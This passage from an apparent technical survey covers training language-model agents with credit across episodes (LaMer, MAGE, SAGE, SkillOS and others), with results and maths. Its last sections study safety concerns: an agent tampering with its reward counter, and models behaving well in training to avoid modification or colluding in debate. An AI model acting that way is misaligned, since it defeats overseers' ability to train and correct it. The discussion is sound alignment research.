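| Content of the memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both (LaMer's default) | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone did best on all three tasks, ahead of the default. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a short plan gives the model more focused guidance than a long record. With records alone, the Sokoban agent solved fewer puzzles than the per-episode baseline, even though its training still credited actions across attempts. The whole Sokoban board is visible, so a record of a failed attempt adds no new facts about it and helps only if the model works out why the attempt failed. Writing a reflection gives the model room to do that. In MineSweeper, a failed attempt does reveal hidden facts,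 such as the position of a mine, and the agent did fairly well with records alone.

### Harder tasks, unfamiliar tasks and training time

Jiang and colleagues tested both agents on games harder than those in training, with up to five boxes in Sokoban and six mines in MineSweeper. Both got worse, but LaMer kept its lead, which was about 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper at the hardest setting.

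They also tested the agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, on two kinds of task that were absent from training: cooling an object before putting it away, and putting away two objects. The training set contained four other kinds.

| ALFWorld task | In training | Prompting only | Per-episode training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Yes | 91.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Examine in light | Yes | 52.9 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
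| Clean and place | Yes | 48.4 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
| Heat and place | Yes | 44.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Cool and place | No | 42.8 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
| Pick two and place | No | 21.2 | 36.0 | 50.2 |

LaMer led by 22.9 and 14.2 points on the two new kinds of task, and by 22.3 points on cleaning, a familiar one. Its advantage therefore carried over to new tasks, but the table gives little reason to think that it grows as tasks become less familiar. The new tasks were also very similar to the old ones. An agent that can heat an object and put it on a shelf needs to learn little more than how to use a fridge to cool one instead. Jiang and colleagues limit their claim to harder versions of the same environments and to fairly similar domains.

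Training LaMer took about twice as long as training the baselines. The attempts in a trial have to run one after another, while independent episodes can run in parallel. In the version they submitted for review, Jiang and colleagues reported that training took two to three times as long, depending on the number of attempts. LaMer also uses more computation for the same number of episodes, because it has to generate reflections and process longer contexts.

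### MAGE: reward for improvement

MAGE, which Yang and colleagues published in March 2026, builds on LaMer but maximizes reward in the last episode instead of the sum of rewards across episodes. They designed it for games against an opponent. An agent that plays three games against the same player can use the first two to find that player's weaknesses, and its play matters most once it knows them. Like LaMer, MAGE starts from Qwen3-4B and uses three episodes per trial, with a written reflection after each. Only the reflections stay in the context.

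The program rewards each episode for its improvement over the previous one. If $R_n$ is the reward of episode $n$, the training reward is

$$D_n=R_n-R_{n-1},\qquad R_0=0$$

Added up over a trial, these differences telescope:

$$D_1+D_2+D_3=R_1+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3$$

The total is the final episode's reward. An action in the second episode gets $D_2+D_3=R_3-R_1$, where $R_1$ acts as a baseline because the action can't affect the first episode. Without a discount, MAGE's objective would therefore count only later episodes.

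But Yang and colleagues train with a cross-episode discount factor of 0.6, and a discount breaks the telescoping. The credit of a first-episode action becomes

$$D_1+0.6\,D_2+0.36\,D_3=0.4\,R_1+0.24\,R_2+0.36\,R_3$$

so the first episode's own reward has a larger weight than the final one. These are also the weights that LaMer puts on solving a task within one, two and three attempts. The agreement follows from LaMer's rule of stopping at the first success. "Solved so far" changes from 0 to 1 at most once, and LaMer gives reward at the moment it changes, which is a reward for improvement.

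The formula that Yang and colleagues print for the credit gives yet another result. Leaving out the discount within episodes, it reads

$$G_n=D_n+\sum_{m=n+1}^{3}0.6^{\,m-n}\,G_m$$

On the right-hand side stands $G_m$, the full credit of a later episode, which already includes the episodes after it. The third episode's improvement therefore enters the first episode's credit twice, once directly and once through the second episode:

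$$G_1=D_1+0.6\,(D_2+0.6\,D_3)+0.36\,D_3=0.4\,R_1-0.12\,R_2+0.72\,R_3$$

The second episode now has a negative weight. MAGE gives 10 for success and −10 for failure, apart from small penalties for invalid moves and long answers. If the agent fails and then succeeds twice, its first-episode actions get a credit of 2. If it fails twice and then succeeds, they get 4.4, so the formula gives more credit for information that takes effect late. Discounting the plain improvements would give 2 and −2.8, which sensibly ranks the earlier success higher.

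The printed formula may contain a notation error. LaMer's formula has the ordinary return of the later episode in that place, with the starting step written as 0. Yang and colleagues number their steps from 1 but keep the 0 in this one term, possibly carried over from LaMer. According to their repository, they built the MAGE program on LaMer's code, which makes it more likely that the program computes the plain discounted sum. If so, the training weights were 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36.

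The three-day robot example shows the effect of the choice of weights. The robot earned daily rewards of 6, 6 and 6 by searching at once, 4, 9 and 9 by mapping, and −8, 10 and 10 by forcing the doors.

| Choice on day 1 | LaMer's weights (1, 0.6, 0.36) | MAGE's weights at 0.6 | Final day only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search at once | 11.76 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Map the building | 12.64 | 7.0 | 9 |
| Force the doors | 1.60 | 2.8 | 10 |

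Both discounted rules rank mapping first and forcing the doors last, whereas an objective that counted only the final day would choose forcing the doors. MAGE's stated aim would remove protection against exploration that sacrifices reward, but its discount keeps some of that protection. The printed formula gives the same credits as the plain sum in this example because the second and third days have equal rewards. LaMer favours mapping by a small margin that depends on the third day. With two days, searching at once would earn 9.6 and mapping 9.4.

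### Opponents, and a second look at LaMer

Yang and colleagues compared MAGE with GiGPO and with their own run of LaMer on five tasks. In Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker, a poker game with three cards, the agent trained against a pool of opponents with fixed styles and was never told which one it was facing. The table gives the success rate in the final episode on tasks like those used in training.

| Method | Kuhn Poker | Tic-Tac-Toe | ALFWorld | Sokoban | Webshop |
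|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (prompting only) | 0.648 | 0.039 | 0.234 | 0.383 | 0.039 |
| GiGPO | 0.656 | 0.414 | 0.883 | 0.719 | 0.797 |
| LaMer | 0.594 | 0.602 | 0.898 | 0.688 | 0.703 |
| MAGE | 0.656 | 0.672 | 0.914 | 0.773 | 1.000 |

MAGE has the best score on every task, though it ties for first in Kuhn Poker. Kuhn Poker scores are of little use for comparing the methods, because the untrained model with a simple prompt already scored 0.648, and Yang and colleagues give 0.656 as the theoretical upper bound. The clearest gains are on Webshop and Tic-Tac-Toe. On Webshop, MAGE's success rate rose from 66.4% in the first episode to 100% after a few more, and on Sokoban it rose from 40.6% to 77.3%.

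LaMer scored below the per-episode baseline in three of the five environments, including Sokoban and Webshop, where Jiang and colleagues had found it well ahead. The small size of the test may explain some of this. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests 128 test tasks per environment. LaMer would then have trailed by 4 tasks on Sokoban, which could easily be chance, and by 12 on Webshop, which is harder to explain that way.

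The set-ups also differed. Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before it acted, while Jiang and colleagues turned that mode off during training to save time. This may be why GiGPO solved 72% of the Sokoban puzzles in one paper and 44% in the other. A stronger baseline leaves less to gain from further attempts. The tests also ran for more episodes than the three LaMer had in training. Yang and colleagues were comparing LaMer with their own method, so they had less reason to look for LaMer's best settings. The same applies to Jiang and colleagues with GiGPO.

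Yang and colleagues' ablation adds to the doubts about Webshop. They kept MAGE's structure and replaced only its reward with LaMer's sum of discounted returns. That version reached a competitive 89.8% on ALFWorld, but its success rate on Webshop rose by only about 0.8 points over the episodes, whereas LaMer gained 21.3 points from the first attempt to the third in Jiang and colleagues' own test. The same objective can evidently produce strong adaptation or almost none, depending on training details that neither paper isolates.

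Another version in this ablation comes close to the experiment missing from LaMer. It kept the trials and reflections but credited each episode only with its own reward, equivalent to $\gamma_{\text{traj}}=0$. The agent still improved from one episode to the next, but its final average was lower than MAGE's. So training with memory alone teaches some adaptation, and credit for improvement across episodes adds to it. How much it adds is less clear, because the full version of MAGE also rewards improvement instead of success.

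MAGE's Tic-Tac-Toe lead over LaMer, 67.2% to 60.2%, may also come partly from training choices unrelated to credit across episodes. Yang and colleagues normalize advantages separately for each opponent, so that an easy opponent doesn't make every move look good. The score fell to 54.7% when they mixed opponents within a group and to 57.8% when they trained mostly against opponents with simple patterns. Each change lowered the score by more than the 7 points that separate the two methods. An agent they trained against a single opponent did slightly better than MAGE against that opponent but adapted more slowly to a stronger one.

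MAGE did well with opponents and tasks outside its training. Against a much stronger search-based Tic-Tac-Toe program that is nearly impossible to beat, it drew 81.2% of its first games and 100% of its last. This shows improvement over a series, but not that the agent learned how this opponent plays, since perfect defence in Tic-Tac-Toe works against any opponent. On a shifted version of Webshop, MAGE scored 96.1%, compared with 68.8% for GiGPO. In Sokoban, it solved 46.1% of three-box puzzles after training only on two-box puzzles.

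### Answering questions without knowing the score

In LaMer and MAGE, the environment shows the agent how an attempt ended. A search agent usually can't get that information from the person asking the question, who doesn't know the answer. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MR-Search, a training method for this case. The model searches, answers and reflects, then searches and answers again, several times over. During training, a checker compares each answer with the correct one and gives a reward. The model never sees the reward, so its reflections rely on the search results and its own reasoning.

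By default, the cross-episode discount factor is 1, and every attempt counts. Since the agent doesn't know when it has succeeded, the sequence continues after a correct answer. An agent that finds the answer on its first attempt and keeps it earns reward every time, so an agent that spends its first attempt gathering information gives up one reward out of several. In LaMer at $\gamma_{\text{traj}}=1$, it would lose no reward as long as a later attempt succeeded.

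To reduce noise, Xiao and colleagues sample several sequences for each question. They calculate how far each answer's reward is above or below the average reward for the same-numbered answer in the other sequences, then add up these differences from the current attempt onwards. This removes any general tendency for later answers to be better than earlier ones. An early search gets positive credit if the answers from that point on were better overall than the corresponding answers in the other sequences.

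MR-Search's reported relative improvements over other reinforcement learning methods range from 9.2% to 19.3% across eight benchmarks. A relative improvement of 10% can mean a rise from 40% to 44% correct, so these figures aren't comparable with the percentage-point gains reported for LaMer. The paper also compares MR-Search with an agent trained on single episodes that, at test time, either reflects and tries again or answers many times and takes the most frequent answer. This is the strongest kind of simple alternative, and MR-Search did better than both versions. Like the GiGPO agent with memory, this baseline wasn't trained to use reflections, so the comparison can't separate the effect of cross-episode credit from that of training with memory.

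Xiao and colleagues also include an option, off by default, to ignore the reward of early attempts, as in E-RL². They found that it helped on ASearcher, a set of questions that take many searches. Keeping only the most recent attempt in the context also worked well, and it stops the context from growing with every attempt.

Some work on language models is also called meta-reinforcement learning but does not credit actions with reward from later episodes. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to the effort that a model spends on a single answer. Jiang and colleagues point out that this work is limited to mathematics problems that the model answers in one turn, without feedback from an environment. The model may explore and revise while it reasons, but the environment never resets, and the reward for the finished answer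 falls in the same episode as the reasoning that led to it, so a per-episode objective can already credit early reasoning with that reward.

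## Building tools as preparation for later tasks

LaMer and MAGE train a language model to learn from its earlier attempts, and the model carries forward advice about one task or one opponent. An agent that can write code can also prepare by building a tool to reuse in later tasks, such as a program that logs in to a service. Many researchers call a stored procedure like this a "skill", whether it is a program or a page of instructions.

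Language models were building reusable tools before anyone trained them on how useful those tools proved. Voyager (2023), an agent that explores Minecraft, saved successful behaviours in a library and retrieved them later. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) credits it with pioneering the skill library. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), Cai and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write tools from worked examples, which a weaker model then used. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this system and its successors relied on prompting, so no training objective measured whether the tools were useful.

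### When training rewards a tool

A cross-episode objective rewards an agent for writing a tool only if three conditions hold:

1. The tool persists after the episode in which the agent wrote it.
2. The trial contains later tasks that differ from the first but can use the same tool.
3. Reward from those later tasks reaches the update for the writing step.

Voyager met the first two conditions, but its developers did not train the model on the outcome.

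LaMer fails the second condition because each trial repeats one task and stops at the first success. A Sokoban agent that wrote a puzzle solver during a failed attempt could use it in the next one, but the solver could contribute to at most one success. A solver written during a successful attempt would earn no later reward, because no attempt follows. In MAGE, Yang and colleagues continue the trial after a success but keep the same task or opponent. The agent can therefore do just as well with a note of what worked, and it earns no extra reward for a tool that would also work on other tasks or against other opponents.

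### What one tool earns under each objective

Suppose a trial has $N$ episodes. Writing a tool lowers the reward of the first episode by $c$ and raises the reward of each later episode by $s$. The table shows the credit for writing the tool minus the credit for not writing it, where $\gamma$ is the cross-episode discount factor.

| Objective | Credit for writing the tool | Training favours writing when |
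|---|---|---|
| Per-episode | $-c$ | never |
| Cumulative, no discount | $(N-1)s-c$ | $c<(N-1)s$ |
| Cumulative, discounted | $s(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{N-1})-c$ | $c<s\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma^{N-1})/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Later episodes only | $(N-1)s$ | always |

With three episodes and LaMer's discount factor of 0.6, the tool has to cost less than $0.96s$. With more episodes the limit rises towards $1.5s$, the ceiling that this discount sets for any preparatory action. A tool that costs 2 points and saves 1 point per later episode shows how much this matters:

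| Episodes in the trial | Per-episode | Cumulative | Discounted at 0.6 | Later episodes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −1 | −1.40 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −1.04 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | 2 | −0.69 | 4 |
| 10 | −2 | 7 | −0.52 | 9 |
| 50 | −2 | 47 | −0.50 | 49 |

The tool gains 47 points over 50 episodes, but the discounted objective still trains the agent not to write it. The weights on later episodes can never sum to more than $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. If writing a tool loses $k$ times as many points as each later use gains, no amount of reuse makes it worth writing under this objective unless $\gamma$ is above $k/(k+1)$. That threshold is about 0.91 for $k = 10$ and 0.99 for $k = 100$.

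MAGE's reward for improvement sets the same upper limit on $c$, but the limit applies in full even in a trial of two episodes. If MAGE's program computes the plain discounted sum of improvements, the first episode has weight $1-\gamma$ and all later episodes together have weight $\gamma$, whatever the length of the trial. Training then favours the tool when $\gamma s>(1-\gamma)c$, which is $c<1.5s$ at $\gamma=0.6$. In a trial of two episodes, this would reward a tool that lowers the first episode's score by 1.2 points and raises the second's by 1 point.

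The later-episodes-only objective errs in the other direction because it puts no limit on early losses. The agent would give up all its reward in the first episode to gain a hundredth of a point in the second.

Both $c$ and $s$ are amounts of reward, and reward may not account for effort. If an agent earns 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, a tool that halves the number of steps earns it no extra reward unless the slower route would have run into a limit on time or text. Writing the tool also loses it no reward if it has steps to spare. $c$ can even be negative, if the tool helps with the task at hand. A per-episode objective then rewards writing the tool, but not any extra work that makes it general. For example, a login function that accepts any email address takes slightly more work to write than one with a fixed address, and that extra work earns reward only when a later task involves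 another user.

### Information about one building, or a tool for all of them

The robot's map helps it only in the building that it shows, but a metal detector would help in any building with metal objects to find. In the Bayes-adaptive formula, mapping improves the belief $b'$, whereas building a detector changes the state $s'$, because the robot now owns something new. A robot that already knew the building perfectly would gain nothing from exploring, but the detector would still help it.

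This difference affects how accurately training credits the map and the detector. A map becomes useless when the trial ends and the building changes, so a cumulative objective counts all of its benefit. A detector could stay useful, but training programs normally clear the persistent state between trials. If the robot builds a detector on the first day of a three-day trial, it gets credit for two days of use, even if the detector would remain useful for a year after training.

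The choice of training tasks also affects what the agent learns. If one detector suits every training building, the outer loop can store its design in the weights, and the robot will build that same detector at the start of each trial. To learn to work out which tool a new kind of task calls for, the robot needs training tasks that call for different tools.

### Why credit for a tool is hard to assign

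An agent often writes a tool long before using it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the agent does not yet know what the later tasks will be, so it has to judge the tool's value from what it can see when it writes the tool. *Mem-T* (2026), which trains agents to build a long-term memory, describes a similar problem. Building the memory takes hundreds of steps, the agent receives reward only when a later question depends on the memory, and most questions are unrelated to most of what the agent stored.

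A later success also has many causes. *HiMPO* (2026) makes this point about single long tasks, where the outcome depends jointly on what the agent stored, which tools it called, what it observed and how it reasoned. The problem gets worse across several tasks. Suppose a tool raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% on one of five later tasks and does nothing for the other four. The total number of successes varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.1, eleven times the tool's effect of 0.1 successes. Reducing the standard error of the comparison to the size of the effect takes about 250 trials with the tool and 250 without it. If the credit counted only the task that used the tool, about 50 of each would be enough.

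Finally, the agent has to find the tool again. If a search of the library misses a good tool, the agent earns no more reward from it than from a useless one, so training can't favor making the good one. Wang, Yan and colleagues compared ways of retrieving skills for an agent they had already trained. When the agent received exactly the skills it had written for similar tasks, it completed 60.7% of test scenarios. Matching the wording of the tasks gave 60.1%, and searching the skills themselves gave 56.0%.

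The most direct way to credit a tool is to compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) places this idea, called counterfactual credit, in a line of reinforcement learning research that goes back to 2002. Running every task twice takes a lot of compute, so other methods rely on signs of use. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) trains only the model that writes memories and keeps the model that reads them fixed. It credits a write when the stored text supplied evidence for a later answer, and penalizes memory growth.

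### SAGE: chains of two tasks

SAGE, a method that Wang, Yan and colleagues developed at Amazon's cloud business, most closely matches the three conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which an agent completes tasks by writing code. AppWorld groups its 750 tasks into 250 scenarios of three, and the tasks in a scenario have similar instructions but different simulated users.

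Each SAGE trial is a chain of two tasks from the same scenario. The agent starts with an empty library. While solving the first task, it writes functions and calls them immediately, and the program saves the ones that run without error. These functions are available in the second task. If $r^1$ and $r^2$ are the ordinary scores for the two tasks, between 0 and 1, the training rewards are

$$R^1=r^1+B,\qquad R^2=r^2+U$$

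where the bonus $B$ is 1 if the agent completes both tasks and uses a skill from the first in the second, and 0 otherwise. The bonus $U$ is 1 if the agent completes the second task with such a skill. The outer loop is a variant of GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task, here eight.

The bonus $B$ carries credit from the second task back to the first only if the agent completes both, so the agent can't earn it by giving up the first task to build something for the second. Writing a skill can still be worthwhile if it lowers the agent's chance of completing the first task. Suppose that chance is 70% without writing a skill, and that an agent that writes one and completes the first task earns $B$ half of the time. Ignoring partial scores, its expected reward for writing is 1.5 times its chance of completing the first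 task, so writing is worthwhile as long as that chance stays above about 47%.

The agent gets the same bonus $B$ for reusing a skill even if it would have completed the second task without it, so a function that saves two lines of code can earn as much as one that makes a hard task possible. In longer chains, $B$ is also the same whether the agent reuses the skill once or five times, because the formula takes the maximum over later tasks instead of the sum. Like a discount, this limits how much an agent can gain by building a tool that it will use often.

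The table gives the results on AppWorld's normal test set. A scenario counts as complete if the agent solves all three of its tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved (%) | Scenarios completed (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with a skill library | 30.7 | 19.6 | 13.4 |
| GRPO without a library | 69.2 | 51.8 | 16.4 |
| SAGE, tested with an empty library | 71.4 | 54.8 | 16.0 |
| SAGE, trained on task scores without the bonuses | 69.8 | 55.4 | 13.1 |
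| SAGE, trained on chains of three tasks | 70.6 | 54.8 | 14.3 |
| SAGE | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 |

SAGE's scenario completion rate was 8.9 percentage points higher than GRPO's. About 3 of those points remained when SAGE had no library, so the other 6 came from the skills. The normal test set has 168 tasks, which make up 56 scenarios, so the difference is five scenarios, averaged over three evaluations of one trained model. SAGE also did better on AppWorld's harder test set, completing 32.4% of scenarios compared with GRPO's 26.9%.

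SAGE solved 72.0% of individual tasks with the library and 71.4% without it, so the extra complete scenarios came mostly from successes being distributed differently across scenarios. This may be because a working skill tends to help the agent complete all three tasks in a scenario, while a faulty one can cause several to fail. The library's clearest benefit was that the agent needed a quarter fewer steps.

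When the agent was trained on task scores alone, it kept its chains and library but received no bonus for reuse, and it completed 5.3 points fewer scenarios. This comes close to the experiment that Jiang and colleagues did not run for LaMer, and it gives the best available estimate of how much rewarding reuse added. The estimate covers both bonuses, however, and $U$ is earned in the same episode as the behaviour it rewards, so credit across episodes accounts for less than 5.3 points.

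Chains of three tasks did worse, although they should have given the agent more reason to write good skills. Wang, Yan and colleagues suggest two causes. The agent writes most of its useful skills in the first task, so most of the credit for writing skills goes to that task, while later tasks earn credit for using them. Attempts at later tasks also start from increasingly different skill libraries, which makes comparisons between attempts noisier. Because the bonus doesn't grow with reuse, a longer chain offers little to offset these problems.

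The circular dependence that Liu and colleagues described for exploration also affected SAGE. An agent that writes broken functions has nothing worth reusing, and one that can't use functions well has no reason to write them. Before training, the model solved fewer tasks with its library (30.7%) than without it (34.7%). When Wang, Yan and colleagues started SAGE from that model, it completed only 25.6% of scenarios, so pretraining on human text was not enough by itself. It completed 60.7% when they first trained the model to imitate 1,129 examples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, writing and using skills.

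### SkillOS: a separate model that looks after the library

In SAGE, the same model solves the tasks and writes the skills. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits these jobs between two models. The executor solves tasks and never changes. The curator reads the record of each finished task and adds, edits or deletes files of written instructions in a shared library. Before each task, a keyword search picks relevant files for the executor.

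The training program groups related tasks, starts each group with an empty library and has the executor work through the tasks in order. The main part of the curator's reward is the executor's average success on the tasks after the first. Smaller parts reward valid edits, a compact library and a good rating from another language model.

This objective also counts only later episodes, but it lacks the main danger of E-RL². The curator acts only after a task is over, so it can't damage the first task, and leaving out that task's reward doesn't hide any loss the curator caused. For the single tool, $c$ is zero apart from the small penalty for a larger library. An agent that writes its tools during the work can lower its reward on the first task, and a later-episodes-only objective would hide that loss.

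On ALFWorld, the simulated household, the executor succeeded on 47.9% of tasks without any memory and 61.2% with the trained curator's library. The best rival method with a memory reached 55.7%. The executor and the curator were both versions of Qwen3-8B. With an untrained copy of the curator, the executor reached 53.1%, so training the curator added about 8 points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, as the untrained curator, it reached 50.7%. The test had only 140 tasks and the trained curator's results varied by 4.6 points, so its 5.5-point lead over the best rival is somewhat uncertain. Google's cloud research group took part in this work, as Amazon's did in SAGE, but both teams trained open Qwen models, so the papers don't show how either company trains the models it sells.

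SkillOS gives the same credit to every edit the curator makes in a group of tasks. An edit after the third of five tasks can affect only the fourth and fifth, and an edit after the last task affects none of them. Each edit therefore gets credit for earlier successes it can't have caused, which adds the kind of noise that ordinary policy gradient methods remove by dropping past reward.

Xiong and Tan (2026), in *EASE*, use nearly the same reward but first filter the edits. An edit has to pass two tests before it enters the update:

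- A later task retrieved the edited skill, or would have retrieved it if the curator had left it alone. The alternative covers deletions, which can help by keeping a bad skill out of the way.
- On at least one such task, the executor's actions differed from its usual actions without skills by more than a threshold.

These tests remove edits that probably had no influence. The edits that pass all receive the same credit for the whole run, so a harmful edit in a successful run is rewarded along with the good ones. Xiong and Tan call the method approximate attribution because a change in behaviour may be due to some other skill. The tests also work against tools for rare situations. If one task in a hundred needs a certain skill and a group has ten tasks, the tests will exclude the edit that created the skill from the update about 90% of the time.

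Xiong and Tan also found that a tool's usefulness depends on the model that uses it. They trained a separate curator for each of several executors and tested every curator with every executor. Each curator did best with the executor it had trained with. Their own curator therefore receives a running summary of the current executor's behavior, including how often its actions fail and how well it recovers. It kept 34.5% to 41.0% fewer skills than other methods on three benchmarks, and the executor retrieved its skills more often.

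### SMITH: testing a tool immediately

Tam and colleagues avoid the long delay by simulating the later tasks as soon as the model has written a tool. In their method, SMITH, the model sees four questions with answers and writes a program to solve questions of that kind, along with a short description of how to call it. A periodically updated copy of the model then tries 16 new, harder questions, and its answers count only if it reaches them by calling the tool. The share of correct answers is the main reward for writing the tool. Half of each training batch is building tools and the other half is using them, so the model learns both.

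All 16 uses count equally, with no discounting. Because the reward is an average, the model earns the same for a tool that solves half of 16 questions as for one that solves half of 1,600. It learns to write tools that work but gets no signal about when a tool is worth writing, because it never has to choose between writing a tool and finishing a task.

Tam and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters on 13 kinds of puzzle and calculation, then tested it on ten other kinds.

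| Method | Accuracy on new kinds of task (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in text, no tools | 55.7 |
| Prompting the same model to write tools, after Cai and colleagues | 58.3 |
| The same prompting with a much larger model | 74.1 |
| CRAFT, a more elaborate prompting method | 76.5 |
| SMITH | 79.9 |

SMITH scored 21.6 points higher than simple prompting and 3.4 points higher than CRAFT, with a standard deviation of 2.2 for SMITH. In a separate comparison, a version that judged each tool on one question instead of 16 scored 73.9, while the full method scored 78.3. Testing on several questions makes it harder for a tool that happens to fit one question to earn full reward. However, the one-question version did better on a benchmark of large tables, so testing on more questions doesn't help on every benchmark.

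The tools also worked for other models. A model with only 350 million parameters scored 11.6% on the new tasks without tools and 42.9% with SMITH's tools.

Shen, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same premise for written skills. They argue that a skill has no correct answer to compare it with, and that its value lies largely in whether it improves an agent's work on later tasks. Their trained skill writer raised average success on two benchmarks by 3.1 and 6.7 points over the best other method for generating skills.

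### Libraries that grow without credit from later tasks

Some systems keep a library for later tasks but train the writing step on present reward. In *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a single model picks a skill from a library, uses it and writes a new one after the task. Shi and colleagues say that the ideal reward for writing would be the improvement on future tasks, but that this is "unavailable at training time". They substitute

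$$R^{\text{write}}=r-\hat U$$

where $r$ is 1 if the agent has just succeeded and 0 if not, and $\hat U$ is the best recent success rate among the skills that the library offered for this task. The agent earns most for writing after a success in an area where its existing skills do badly.

Neither term depends on what the new skill contains. After the same success, clear and confused instructions earn the same reward, so training doesn't directly favor clear ones. Later success affects the ratings of stored skills, which train the model to choose skills well, but the step in which the model wrote a skill gets no credit for that later success.

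*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) has a similar gap. It trains a controller to decide when an agent should store, retrieve or tidy up its memories, but concedes that tidying may help later tasks without receiving credit for it.

Skill1 still solved 97.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO, which had no library, and it led by 10.1 points on Webshop. An agent can therefore gain a lot from a library even if training does not credit the writing step with reward from later tasks, as long as the agent stores only procedures that have just worked and learns to choose among them. In both benchmarks, though, solving a task yields a useful skill with almost no extra work. The agent never has to delay a task to build something first, which is the case where the objectives for the single tool differ most.

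## How credit from later episodes removes per-episode myopia

Under per-episode credit, an agent gets no credit for building a tool that only helps in later episodes. This is a defect for a designer who wants the agent to build a library of reusable tools, but some safety researchers see it as an advantage because the agent also gets no credit for unwanted preparation.

Suppose the robot can spend part of its first day tampering with the counter that records its finds, so that every object counts double from the next morning. It finds 4 objects on the first day instead of 6, but the 6 it finds on the second day count as 12. The cumulative objective gives tampering 16 points, compared with 13 for mapping the building and 12 for searching right away. Under per-episode credit, tampering gets 4 and searching gets 6, so training makes tampering rarer. The cumulative objective only adds up points,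 so it treats mapping and tampering the same way, as a loss now and a gain later.

In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher David Lindner uses this kind of tampering to explain the appeal of short-sighted training. The method he describes, from *MONA* (2025), is stricter than per-episode credit. It trains the agent only on the reward for its next action, so the update leaves out whatever that action makes possible later. Lindner adds that this doesn't prevent all bad behaviour, since an agent can still win approval by bad means within a single step. Per-episode credit has the same limit within each episode. If the robot could rig the counter in ten minutes and earn reward from it the same day, per-episode training would reinforce the tampering.

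*non myopia stories*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives further reasons for concern about models that optimize for what happens after the current episode. Such a model might behave well in training only so that training changes it less. It might avoid some actions to keep training from reinforcing them. And if two models debate each other repeatedly so that a human can judge their claims, they might cooperate instead of exposing each other's errors.

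### Short contexts, small discounts and models that don't plan

Per-episode myopia depends on which rewards count when training reinforces an agent's behaviour, whereas a short context limits what the agent can remember. An agent that remembers nothing can still change the world in ways that affect its later episodes, and an objective that counts later reward will reinforce the changes that help. Conversely, if Jiang and colleagues had trained LaMer with $\gamma_{\text{traj}}=0$, the model would still have read all its earlier attempts but received no credit for actions that helped later ones.

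A small cross-episode discount factor weakens the incentive to prepare without removing it. With a factor of 0.1, an action that loses 1 point now and gains 11 in the next episode still gets more credit than its alternative. The discount within an episode is set separately, so an agent can give full weight to reward a thousand steps later in the same episode and still be per-episode myopic.

A model may also fail to plan ahead even when its training objective is not myopic. In Norman and Clune's bandit, most RL² networks learned to pull the safe arm every time, although exploration would have earned far more reward under the cumulative objective. A better outer loop could have changed their behaviour without any change in the objective.

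"Myopic" can also describe a model. In *non myopia stories*, a model is myopic if it cares only about what happens in the current training episode. Myopic training doesn't guarantee a model that is myopic in this sense.

### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish incentives that are present, revealed and pursued, using the example of a news recommender that earns reward for predicting clicks. If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive away the difficult ones is present. It stays hidden as long as the training updates don't reflect how recommendations change the audience. Even when a training method reveals the incentive, the recommender may not pursue it by actually driving users away, because that is hard to learn or because better predictions bring a larger gain.

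A learner may not pursue an incentive even when it is revealed, so if a learner doesn't pursue one, that is little evidence that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any revealed incentive. A learner passes if it behaves as if the incentive were not there.

The first is a prediction problem with no inputs. At every step the learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean 0, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected loss at the current step. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be 0 at the next step instead of having variance $\sigma^2$. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes $\sigma^2$ from the next step's expected loss, so it lowers the total whenever $\sigma^2$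 is above 0.25.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating always loses 1/2 at the current step and gains 1 at the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. The agent observes nothing, not even its previous action, and its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, with a discount factor of zero, so each step acts as a one-step episode and the previous action is the state that persists between episodes. An agent that cooperates fails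 the test, because the designers wanted an agent that never gives up present reward for later reward.

### Which learners failed

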